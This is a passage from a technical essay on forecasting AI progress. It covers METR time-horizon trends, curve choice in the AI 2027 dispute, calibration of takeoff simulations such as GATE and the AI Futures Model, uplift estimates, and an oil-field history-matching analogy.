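The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. With the new set, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days with the old one. The estimate also depends on the starting date, since the new set gives 131 days when the fit starts in 2023. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about five months between June 2023 and February 2026 on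 a separate benchmark, for which a language model estimated how long the tasks would take people.

AI systems soon outgrew the larger set as well. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record holder, reached about 12 hours. The 95 per cent interval for that estimate, 5.3 to 66 hours, allows anything from almost no improvement on the five-hour record to a doubling every three weeks. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

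The intervals are wide partly because the estimates depend heavily on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its measured horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. The human times are also uncertain, because for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks METR had no usable set of timed attempts and relied on an expert's estimate.

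Most of these errors affect the horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is more reliable because, as with estimates of training compute, a constant-factor error does not affect it.

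An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This is a real possibility because most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) concedes that such an error could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. The effect is probably modest. If people need only half as long for the longest tasks as METR assumes, there has been one fewer doubling since 2024, and the doubling time is about 100 days instead of 89. Random errors in the task lengths can also inflate the horizons of the most capable systems. In a separate note, METR (2026) estimates the correction at roughly 30 per cent but cannot rule out values from zero to 60 per cent.

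### What the tasks leave out

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. AI research also involves choosing what to work on and judging results that no program can score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. AI systems' judgement is weaker, since METR's researchers found none of the new evaluations the systems designed for them useful, and the systems scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. A curve fitted to the older tasks may therefore give a reasonable date for automated coding but one that is much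 too early for automated research.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from inside AI companies. Naam estimates that the trend implied an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best systems in September 2026, while the corresponding horizons on real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the 26.7-hour figure from Epoch AI's capabilities index, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would leave the doubling time unchanged. Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October, which is more of a problem for forecasters, though four months is a short record.

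### Exponential and accelerating curves

Suppose the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every τ months. Exponential growth means that τ stays the same:

H(t) = H₀ 2^(t/τ)

Growth is faster than exponential, or superexponential, if doublings get shorter. In the version that forecasters have used most, each doubling takes a fixed fraction δ less time than the one before. The first takes τ, the second τ(1−δ), the third τ(1−δ)², and n doublings together take

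τ (1 − (1−δ)ⁿ) / δ

As n grows, (1−δ)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches τ/δ. Infinitely many doublings fit into that finite time, so the horizon becomes infinite τ/δ months from now. Solving the same expression for n gives the curve itself:

H(t) = H₀ (1 − δt/τ)^(ln 2 / ln(1−δ))

The exponent is negative (−6.6 if δ is 10 per cent), so H goes to infinity as the bracket falls to zero, and the formula has no meaning after the date this happens.

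Take a horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR's older tasks can measure reliably, and a target of 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. That is 9.3 doublings. With a current doubling time of four months, the dates depend on δ as follows:

| Reduction in each doubling time (δ) | Months until 10,000 hours | Months until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| none (exponential) | 37 | never |
| 5% | 30 | 80 |
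| 10% | 25 | 40 |
| 20% | 17 | 20 |

Waiting to see which curve is right would give a forecaster little warning if it is the faster one. After one year, the exponential gives 128 hours and the 10 per cent curve gives 167, a difference much smaller than the current error bars. After two years, they give about 1,000 and 6,600 hours. That difference would be hard to miss, but by then the 10 per cent curve is within about a month of the target.

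Curves with different shapes and initial doubling times can also give the same forecast date. An accelerating curve that starts with a six-month doubling time and has a δ of 10 per cent reaches 10,000 hours in 37 months, as does an exponential with a constant four-month doubling time. An exponential with a constant six-month doubling time takes a year and a half longer.

METR compared curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is an accelerating curve. However, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to the newer measurements, and all four match equally well. The exponential gives a 95 per cent interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for reaching a horizon of 125 years, while one of the accelerating shapes gives July 2028 to March 2032.

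### The dispute over AI 2027

The choice of curve became controversial after the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its supporting forecast concerned a superhuman coder, an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. One of the forecast's two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's 80 per cent horizons. The two main forecasters gave exponential and accelerating curves roughly equal weight. Both curves began in 2025 with a 15-minute horizon and a central doubling time of 4.5 months, and the accelerating curve used a δ of 10 per cent.

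A computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the forecast and its code later that year. One objection was that neither curve was fitted to METR's full record. The forecasters had instead extrapolated from the recent pace. They varied the initial doubling time between simulations but treated the 15 minutes and the 10 per cent as exact.

Extending the curves back six years, to about the release of GPT-2, roughly tests how well they match the past. METR's seven-month trend reduces 15 minutes to 0.7 seconds. The accelerating curve gives 1.7 seconds, which is fairly close, while the 4.5-month exponential gives about 0.01 seconds. The accelerating curve therefore describes the whole period better than the 4.5-month exponential does. But a slow exponential followed by a faster one from 2024 would also describe it, and that pattern gives no reason to expect further acceleration.

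titotal's more damaging point concerned the infinity. At the central values the accelerating curve becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, whatever the starting horizon and whatever level a superhuman coder requires. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date in the simulation was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

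The required level should have been one of the most important judgements in the forecast. One forecaster set it at 1.5 months of human work and the other at 10 years, an 80-fold difference. With a 4.5-month exponential, these levels are 45 and 73 months away. On the accelerating curve they are 29 and 37 months away, so a disagreement worth more than two years shrinks to about eight months. (These figures leave out the extra speed-up that the forecasters added for AI-assisted research, which made even their "exponential" case grow faster than exponentially.)

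titotal also found the arguments for acceleration weak. The forecasters had suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. With a δ of 10 per cent it would take only about 60 per cent as long. titotal doubted this because examples and tutorials for short tasks are plentiful, while a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience. Another argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them. That works against acceleration, if anything, because shrinking delays make progress between releases look faster than it was.

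Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*. They dropped the argument about release delays and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors. They agreed that their choice of accelerating function was fairly arbitrary, but defended modelling acceleration without direct data, arguing that leaving out an important factor is also an assumption. They considered their model the least bad one available. Lifland added that someone confident that horizons don't accelerate by themselves would still put the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10 per cent. The updated model gave an overall probability of about 25 to 40 per cent.

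The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) repeats their main theoretical argument. If AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, their horizon will be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend must eventually rise faster than any exponential. Lifland found this more persuasive at long horizons, because the step from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than the step from 1-day to 10-day tasks, but thought the case was less clear for horizons of weeks.

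The argument is sound, since in the logistic formula the horizon becomes infinite when v reaches zero, which does not require infinite ability. But it does not establish when the acceleration starts or why δ should be constant. Horizons could grow exponentially for years and then shoot up within months, or the acceleration could already be under way. METR accepts that horizons will probably accelerate eventually, but notes that there is little data on how strongly. In the AI Futures Model, changing only the parameter for the strength of this acceleration can move the predicted date of the first system that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

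### Rival explanations of the recent speed-up

The faster growth since 2024 might seem to settle the matter in favour of acceleration, but it has at least two other possible causes.

The first is a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning. When this training used only a small share of compute, developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. Raising its share from 1 per cent to half is a fiftyfold increase, on top of any growth in the total, and developers can do this only once. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold, and expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of spending.

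AI assistance with research is the other possible cause of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3), and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research. AI assistance can hardly explain a speed-up that began in 2024, but it could have since replaced reinforcement learning as the main cause.

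These explanations fit the same record of slow and then fast doublings, but they lead to very different forecasts. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and keeps doubling every three months, as it has recently, it reaches 10,000 hours in 28 months. If the boost is over and doublings take seven months again, it takes 65 months. If acceleration is inherent and each doubling, starting from three months, is 10 per cent shorter than the last, it takes 19 months.

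Epoch AI's capabilities index also shows the speed-up, which makes it less likely that the speed-up is an artifact of METR's tasks. However, the two measures are not fully independent, because both depend heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so both measures may overstate how much AI progress has sped up on other tasks.

For a takeoff model, the cause of the speed-up matters as much as the pace. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that anyone who accepts the speed-up has to raise their estimate of one of two links in the feedback loop between AI capability and research. If AI did the extra work, a moderate gain in capability produced a large gain in research labour, and that link is stronger than Davidson had thought. If progress became easier, for example through reinforcement learning, research effort produces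 more capability than earlier estimates implied. But this second inference holds only if the gains from reinforcement learning continue. If they were a one-off, they raised the measured return to research for a few years and are weak evidence of the return after automation.

More data could separate some of these explanations. If the expansion of reinforcement learning was the main cause, growth should slow once reinforcement learning has a large and stable share of compute. If doubling times keep getting shorter after that, inherent acceleration and AI-assisted research both remain possible. Data from a company that used little AI in its own research could distinguish the two, because horizons there should keep accelerating only if the acceleration is inherent.

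## Calibrating full simulations with many parameters

A curve fitted to time horizons can't show what would happen if companies bought fewer chips or if AI took over half of their coding, because its equation has no variable for either. Full simulations include such variables and model how they affect each other over time. This makes them better suited to studying takeoff, but modellers have to set dozens of parameters, and past data provide little evidence about many of them.

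### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model starts from an estimate of the training compute an AI would need, with 2022 algorithms, to do every economically useful task. As effective compute grows in the model, AI systems take over more of the tasks in hardware and software research, and the resulting chips and algorithms add to effective compute.

Epoch AI wrote the code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, summarises 10,000 runs with randomly drawn parameter values. This method, Monte Carlo simulation, shows how uncertainty about the parameters affects the forecast. The result is only as good as the distributions the modeller chose for the parameters.

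Data supported some of those choices. Davidson used records of graphics chips from 2006 to 2022 to estimate the returns to hardware research at about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. The training requirement is much less certain. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ operations. *GATE* cites an estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, which is about a trillionth of Davidson's median.

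Takeoff speed also depends directly on a judgement about the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks and one that can do them all. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* notes that differences in brain size between more and less able people amount to less than one order of magnitude of compute, which suggests a small gap. It also notes that GPT-4 used about two orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and that the improvement looks smaller than the step from a fifth of all jobs to all of them, which suggests a larger gap. Davidson used considerations like these to arrive at a distribution from one to nine orders of magnitude, densest around four. If effective compute kept growing twelve- to fifteenfold a year, with no help from automation, crossing the gap would take about 11 months at the low end and eight years at the high end.

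### GATE

GATE simulates the world economy. Each year, an imaginary planner decides how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital, to maximise the value of consumption over time. Investment raises effective compute, which allows more tasks to be automated. Automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI.

The economic parameters mostly come from published statistics and estimates, such as the size of the labour force and the rate at which capital wears out. For software research, Epoch AI uses the discovery equation with annual research spending, I, as the input:

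g_A = θ I^λ A^(−β)

Epoch AI starts from the λ of about 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for Stockfish. It multiplies this by 0.35, an estimate of how much the research workforce responds to extra money, which gives 0.14. For β it divides 0.4 by 1.25, a typical estimate of r for software, and gets 0.32. That leaves the productivity constant, θ, which Epoch AI solves for. With A set to 1, spending at $5 billion a year and algorithmic efficiency growing at 70 per cent a year,

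θ = 0.7 × (5 × 10⁹)^(−0.14) = 0.0307

The simulation therefore starts at the 70 per cent growth rate it was calibrated to, whatever the values of λ and β. If λ were 1, the top of GATE's range, a θ of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ would match the same rate. But a hundredfold increase in spending would then speed up discovery by a factor of 100, compared with 1.9 at the default λ. The starting rate is also doubtful, because 70 per cent as a continuous rate is about a doubling each year, slower than any of the central estimates of algorithmic progress compared earlier.

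Most of the automation parameters are judgements. In GATE, full automation requires 10^36.5 operations, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41, based on Ajeya Cotra's comparisons with the brain and with evolution. The model also assumes that AI could automate 10 per cent of tasks at the start of 2025, a share that nobody can observe directly. The default gap between the requirements for 20 per cent and full automation is about six orders of magnitude, compared with Davidson's four, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for it is weak.

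The ceiling on algorithmic efficiency is even harder to estimate. Current methods could improve by about ten orders of magnitude according to an estimate based on the theoretical minimum compute for recognising images, or about twelve according to a comparison with the brain. Epoch AI chose a much lower default, partly because efficiency had improved by roughly four orders of magnitude since 2014 and another four seemed reasonable to expect. The paper gives the default as 10⁴ in a table but 10⁵ in the text, and the permitted range is 50 to 10⁸.

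With its median parameters, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, and a simpler calculation gives the same year. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If effective compute grew twelve- to fifteenfold a year, it would reach the assumed requirement of 10^36.5 in nine or ten years. The match is partly luck, since investment and algorithms follow different paths in GATE, but it shows how much the date depends on the assumed requirement.

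Epoch AI tests the simulation mainly for numerical errors, and these tests don't compare the model with history. One test compares the planner's solution with a simpler policy, which should never do better. Because the optimiser can fail, Epoch AI also advises users who get a surprising result to change the parameters slightly and see whether the result persists.

### The AI Futures Model, step by step

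AI Futures Project notes that neither GATE nor the Full Takeoff Model is claimed to describe progress after full automation well. Its own model, published in December 2025, focuses on that period. It has 33 parameters, according to Thomas Kwa in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

The group expresses METR's time horizon trend as a function of effective compute, E, instead of date. It then extends the trend to the horizon it thinks an "automated coder" would need. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

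**Automated coding.** The share of coding tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of E:

f = 1.05 / (1 + e^(−v (ln E − ln E₀)))

The curve levels off at 105 per cent, so AI reaches full automation at a finite level of E. The group solves for the slope v and midpoint E₀ that make f equal 1 at the automated coder's level of E and reproduce the group's estimate of how much AI helps programmers today. AI and human labour on the different tasks then combine with an elasticity of substitution of only one third, so the tasks that AI does badly limit the total. The next equation raises the combined coding labour, L, to the power 0.5 to allow for the stepping-on-toes effect.

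**Experiment throughput.** Coding labour and compute for experiments, K, determine how many experiments the company can run:

X = [α K^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

With ρ at about −0.155, the elasticity of substitution is 0.87. Compute therefore limits progress eventually, however many coders a company has.

The value of those experiments depends on **research taste** (Q), the skill of choosing and interpreting them. In the model, human taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each tenfold increase in E, and an AI replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than its own.

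**New efficiency.** Research effort is taste multiplied by throughput, and it enters the discovery equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) Q X

The gain in A raises E, and the cycle starts again.

| Parameter | Value in December 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and staff of the leading company | A series over time | Data for the past, projections after that |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 5.5 months | METR's data, with judgement about which period to use |
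| Change in that doubling time | Gets shorter | Mostly theoretical argument |
| Horizon of an automated coder | 3 years (Daniel Kokotajlo), 125 years (Eli Lifland) | Judgement |
| Effective compute of an automated coder | Follows from the three rows above | Solved for |
| Present help from AI in coding | Like having 1.8 times as many engineers | Judgement from limited evidence |
| Slope and midpoint of the automation curve | Follow from the two rows above | Solved for |
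| Speed-up from unlimited coders | 2 to 201 times (90 per cent interval) | Judgement about a thought experiment |
| Taste of a top researcher relative to the median | 3.7 times | Judgement |
| Improvement in AI taste with effective compute | 2.1 on the group's scale | Analogy with other skills |

Only the first two rows rely directly on long series of measurements. The values that the group solves for depend on the judgements, although they look more objective.

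### How fast research taste improves

The time from an automated coder to superintelligence is very sensitive to the last row of the table. Suppose AI does all the research, compute and coding labour are fixed, and taste rises as A^m. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m is larger than β. The simplest fully automated model has the same form, with λ in place of m.

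AI Futures Project describes the result by the ratio b, which compares the time for one doubling of the research speed-up with the time for the doubling before it. To double taste, A has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/m), and this changes the growth rate of A by a factor of 2^(1−β/m). Each doubling therefore takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the last. In the December median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20 per cent longer. In 38 per cent of the group's simulations b is below 1, which means that better taste alone would make progress accelerate. In 17 per cent it is below 0.7, roughly the value in the takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*.

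Data on past progress can't narrow this distribution much, because AI taste hardly affected that progress. If a company always uses the better of the researcher's taste and the AI's, then with the group's bell curve, an AI one standard deviation below the median researcher raises the company's average taste by about 2 per cent. An AI equal to the median raises it by 12 per cent, and one at the 99.9th percentile more than triples it. An effect of a few per cent would be undetectable in records of algorithmic efficiency, where estimates of annual growth differ severalfold. So if AI taste stayed low until recently, slow and fast improvement in taste would fit the past data equally well.

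The group instead looked at how quickly AI systems had moved through the range of human ability on a variety of measures of other skills, and assumed that research taste would follow a similar course. This is better than a guess, but it may overestimate how quickly taste improves. People can measure such progress only where they have a test with clear scores, and AI developers can train systems on such tests. Good taste takes longer to recognise, sometimes years. It may also depend on recent experience of experiments, which goes out of date as research moves on. If so, taste could not keep improving quickly on a fixed supply of compute.

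An independent guess gives a similar value. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* suggests that a tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI up about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, with "huge error bars". Given the 3.7-fold difference between top and median researchers, the group's median m of 0.248 corresponds to about 1.35 standard deviations, and acceleration would require about 1.7. The comparison is loose because Redwood's figure is in addition to gains in speed and in the number of copies, but the difference between 1.35 and 1.7 is small relative to the uncertainty in either guess.

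Forecasters have begun to adjust the taste parameter based on direct tests of research taste. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's summer revision, cites a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Preliminary results put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with "expert humans" on research-taste tasks whose answers can be checked. Lifland raised two estimates in response, while Kokotajlo's values were already similar or higher. A third forecaster in the group also took the results into account. The table puts each forecaster's taste values into the December median case and keeps β at 0.315.

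| Taste values | Improvement with effective compute | Top researcher relative to median | m | Each doubling of the speed-up takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, summer 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Third forecaster | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

Colleagues who work on the same model and have seen the same evidence chose taste values on both sides of the threshold. The forecasters also differ on other parameters, so these rows are not their full predictions.

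Anthropic has built another test, called TASTE, which measures how well AI systems judge research proposals. Because experts often disagree about proposals, TASTE concentrates on cases where experienced AI safety researchers agree, and scores an AI by its agreement with them. Such a test can show when AI reaches the level of good researchers, but not how fast its taste improves after that, because an AI with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

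The model also extrapolates research taste far beyond the human range. If three standard deviations of taste multiply the value of an experiment by 3.7, then nine multiply it by about 50. Kwa has questioned whether anyone can know this. A survey of 12 people gave some support for constant gains per standard deviation, but only between median and top researchers. Kwa also thinks that averaging taste across a company's staff may understate the influence of its best researchers, who set the direction for everyone else. The group agreed that a different average might be better but had not had time to change it.

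### Sensitivity and imposed correlations

The parameters that affect when an automated coder arrives are mostly different from those that affect what happens afterwards. The arrival date depends most on the choice of time-horizon curve, the current doubling time and the required horizon. After that, how fast taste improves matters most, though several other parameters could stretch the remaining time beyond six and a half years. These include the slowdown from running experiments with a tenth of the compute, and the speed-up from unlimited coders, which has a 90 per cent interval spanning a factor of 100.

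Takeoff can be fairly quick without acceleration from taste alone, because the model also includes growing compute and better automated coding. In the median simulation with Lifland's parameters, superintelligence arrives five years after the automated coder. It arrives within three years in 43 per cent of the simulations and within one year in 26 per cent. Lifland's own probabilities are higher, at 60 and 30 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production.

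Early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in the simulations. Of the simulations in which AI matches *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder by 2027, 35 per cent have doublings that shorten faster than in the *AI 2027* forecast, compared with 17 per cent of all simulations. Part of this pattern comes from the equations, since some parameters strengthen the effects of automation both before and after AI reaches that level. The rest arises because the group correlated the parameters for coding and taste, so a simulation with fast progress in one usually has fast progress in the other.

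This may well be realistic, but the simulations can't provide evidence for it, because the group built the correlation into them. Kokotajlo has doubts about the pattern because, if full automation comes late, companies will have accumulated far more compute by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. He wrote in December that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about parameter values.

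### What the revisions tested

Modellers can't yet compare these simulations with a real takeoff, but past revisions show which parts have been unreliable. When new data moved the Full Takeoff Model's AGI date from 2040 to around 2030, the equations stayed the same, so the ten-year error was in the inputs.

The AI Futures group's revision of December 2025 was different. At median parameter values, the model for *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons accelerated and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031, which is three to five years later. The group breaks down the five-year difference as follows:

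| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year later |
| Compute for experiments included as a research input | about 1 year later |
| New parameter estimates, mainly for time horizons | about 1 year later |

In the last row, 0.6 years came from new measurements, which showed that 80 per cent horizons had grown more slowly than the old parameters predicted. Nearly all of the rest came from changes to the group's modelling choices.

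The largest item partly corrects a mistake. The forecasters had unknowingly set β to zero in the old model, so a lasting doubling of research productivity would have permanently doubled the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. They had also overestimated systems between today's and the superhuman coder, and a bug in the code accounted for about half of that overestimate.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that some newspapers overstated the revision by comparing the most likely date in the old forecast with the median of the new one. The change was still large relative to the stated uncertainty, since the new model gave only a 9 per cent chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date. A Monte Carlo simulation varies the parameters of one set of equations, so its intervals don't include the chance that the equations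 are wrong. Lifland had allowed for this informally by moving the old forecast's median from December 2028 to 2030, and made a similar adjustment to the new one.

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also became about a year and a half earlier. METR's new task set and several new AI systems had shown faster growth in time horizons, so the forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

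Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier, which is roughly a third of the shift. The change may have been a sensible response to the evidence, but because he revised the target along with the trend, the new date is a weaker test of the old model.

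The summer revision changed the model's structure again. The group had assumed that a company benefits from a better algorithm as soon as someone discovers it, but the company has to train a new system first. Including this delay made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. Ord makes a similar point about generation time. The change came from the group's work on a policy scenario rather than from new data.

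A second correction concerned the group's calibration, which had assumed that present progress is as fast as it would be without AI assistance. This approximation was convenient when AI helped little, but if AI is already speeding up research, it underestimates how fast effective compute is growing. Each gain in time horizon then seems to need less effective compute than it does, so the simulation, which does include AI assistance, reaches those gains too early. This problem will affect every model fitted to recent data as AI contributes more to the progress used as a baseline.

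### A model with eight parameters

Kwa built a smaller model in about 15 hours to see which of the AI Futures group's conclusions depend on its details. It drops time horizons and research taste and keeps two equations:

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^a C^c A^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v (ln(CA) − ln E½)))

Here L is human labour, C is compute, f is the share of AI research that AI can do, and E½ is the level of effective compute at which f is one half. The model assumes that people work only on the remaining tasks and that the automated ones take no time. Human labour is therefore multiplied by 2 when AI does half of the work and by 100 when it does 99 per cent. Because f never quite reaches 1, the model never reaches full automation.

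Kwa calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses" taken from other models and from conversations. In the model, algorithmic efficiency initially grows fivefold a year, and compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. AI does between 25 and 50 per cent of the research at the start of 2026. β is between 0.3 and 1, and the slope of automation, 1/v, is between 1.5 and 4.2.

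In the median simulation, AI does 99 per cent of AI research in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have research output between 300 and 3,000 times its present level. Kwa found that the date of 99 per cent automation depends mainly on β and v. Labour's share of research matters little, because automation multiplies labour while companies keep adding compute, so progress is fast whichever input has more weight.

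Most of the forecast can be worked out by hand. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year, which adds 2.56 a year to its natural logarithm. Going from 37.5 to 99 per cent automation requires the log-odds of f to rise by 5.1. At that pace, the rise takes 5.7 years if 1/v is in the middle of its range, 3 years if it is at the bottom and 8.4 years if it is at the top. Automation would therefore reach 99 per cent between about 2029 and 2034. The full simulation adds faster research and slower growth in compute, which partly offset each other.

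METR's note concludes that the AI Futures group's results are fairly robust to simplification. The two models' similar dates are some evidence for this, but the models are not independent. Kwa took the compute projection after 2030 largely from the larger model, and the parameter guesses come from the same small community of forecasters. The comparison also covers only automation dates. Kwa's model leaves out research taste, so it can't test the larger model's predictions about what happens after automation.

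Kwa wanted to run the model on data from before 2026 but thought this probably wasn't feasible. AI did very little AI research before 2025, so the historical data contain almost none of the effect it models.

### Whether uplift data can narrow the forecast

Kwa argued that modellers should replace time horizons with uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies researchers' output. The AI Futures Model's date for automated coding could move by two decades, depending on how strongly horizons accelerate. Kwa thought that even rough estimates of uplift would give much tighter intervals. Lifland was sceptical, and also thought it implausible to be so confident of 99 per cent automation before 2040. Kwa replied that the model's output was narrower than Kwa's own overall view.

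Kwa then gave an example of how uplift could count against some late dates for automation. Suppose that AI made the research workforce 1.6 times as productive at the start of 2026. In the simple model, this means that AI did 37.5 per cent of the work. If the share a year earlier was at most 20 per cent, the log-odds of automation rose by at least 0.88 in a year. If they kept rising at that rate, AI would do 95 per cent of the work by the time its horizon reached 14 years, whereas Lifland's model required a horizon of 125 years. Kwa calculated that automation would then arrive before about 2045, even if horizons grew only exponentially.

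Lifland answered that there was very little evidence about present uplift or the shape of the curve. This matters because the forecast is sensitive to the uplift estimate. The 1.6 in the example was an outdated figure from the group's website, and the correct figure was 1.8. With 1.8, AI did 44 per cent of the work and the log-odds rose by 1.16 instead of 0.88, so the time needed to reach 95 per cent at a constant slope fell from about four years to less than three. Both 1.6 and 1.8 were guesses. The two people's views had moved closer by the end of the discussion. They agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026, and Lifland mainly doubted that the improvement would be large.

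The AI Futures Project moved toward Kwa's approach that summer. It now estimates when the automated coder will arrive in three ways, from time horizons, company revenue and uplift, and gives uplift the most weight. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median values are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months.

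The present level is the weakest input. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest credible value, while responses to a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, 1.04 gives 44 months and 4 gives 13. That range is much narrower than two decades, but it assumes fixed values for the doubling time and the target, and neither is well known.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement would be more convincing if different people had set the parameters for each method without knowing what the others implied. The group admits that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing its parameter values. All three methods also stop at the automated coder, so their agreement is no evidence of how fast research taste improves after that.

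In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said it expected another year of data to narrow the forecast on average, but thought the forecast could easily widen. If progress is slower than expected, more of the forecast falls in later years, when compute and staff grow more slowly, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is needed produces a wider range of dates.

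## How well-fitted models of oil fields, climate, epidemics and world growth fared

Modellers in other fields have also fitted equations with many unknowns to a short record and used them to forecast conditions outside it. Some have been able to check their forecasts, either because enough time passed or because they built a test with a known answer. Their experience shows how misleading a good fit can be, and they have developed several remedies that takeoff modellers could use.

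### An oil field with known answers

Petroleum engineers call calibration "history matching". They adjust the properties of the rock in a simulated oil field until the simulated wells produce what the real wells produced, then run the simulation forward. There are many more unknown properties than independent measurements, so infinitely many combinations of properties can match the observations, according to *Reservoir History Matching of the Norne field with generative exotic priors* (2024).

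In a real field nobody can examine enough of the rock to learn which combination was right. Jonathan Carter's group at Imperial College London avoided this problem by inventing a field. *An analysis of history matching errors* (Tavassoli, Carter and King, 2005) describes a two-dimensional slice of layered rock with only three unknowns: the throw of a fault (how far the layers on one side have slipped) and the permeabilities of the good and the poor sand (how easily fluid flows through each). The simulator produces 36 months of data on oil production, water production and water injection. *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (2020), which uses the field as a benchmark, describes a library of 159,661 runs with randomly chosen values of the three unknowns.

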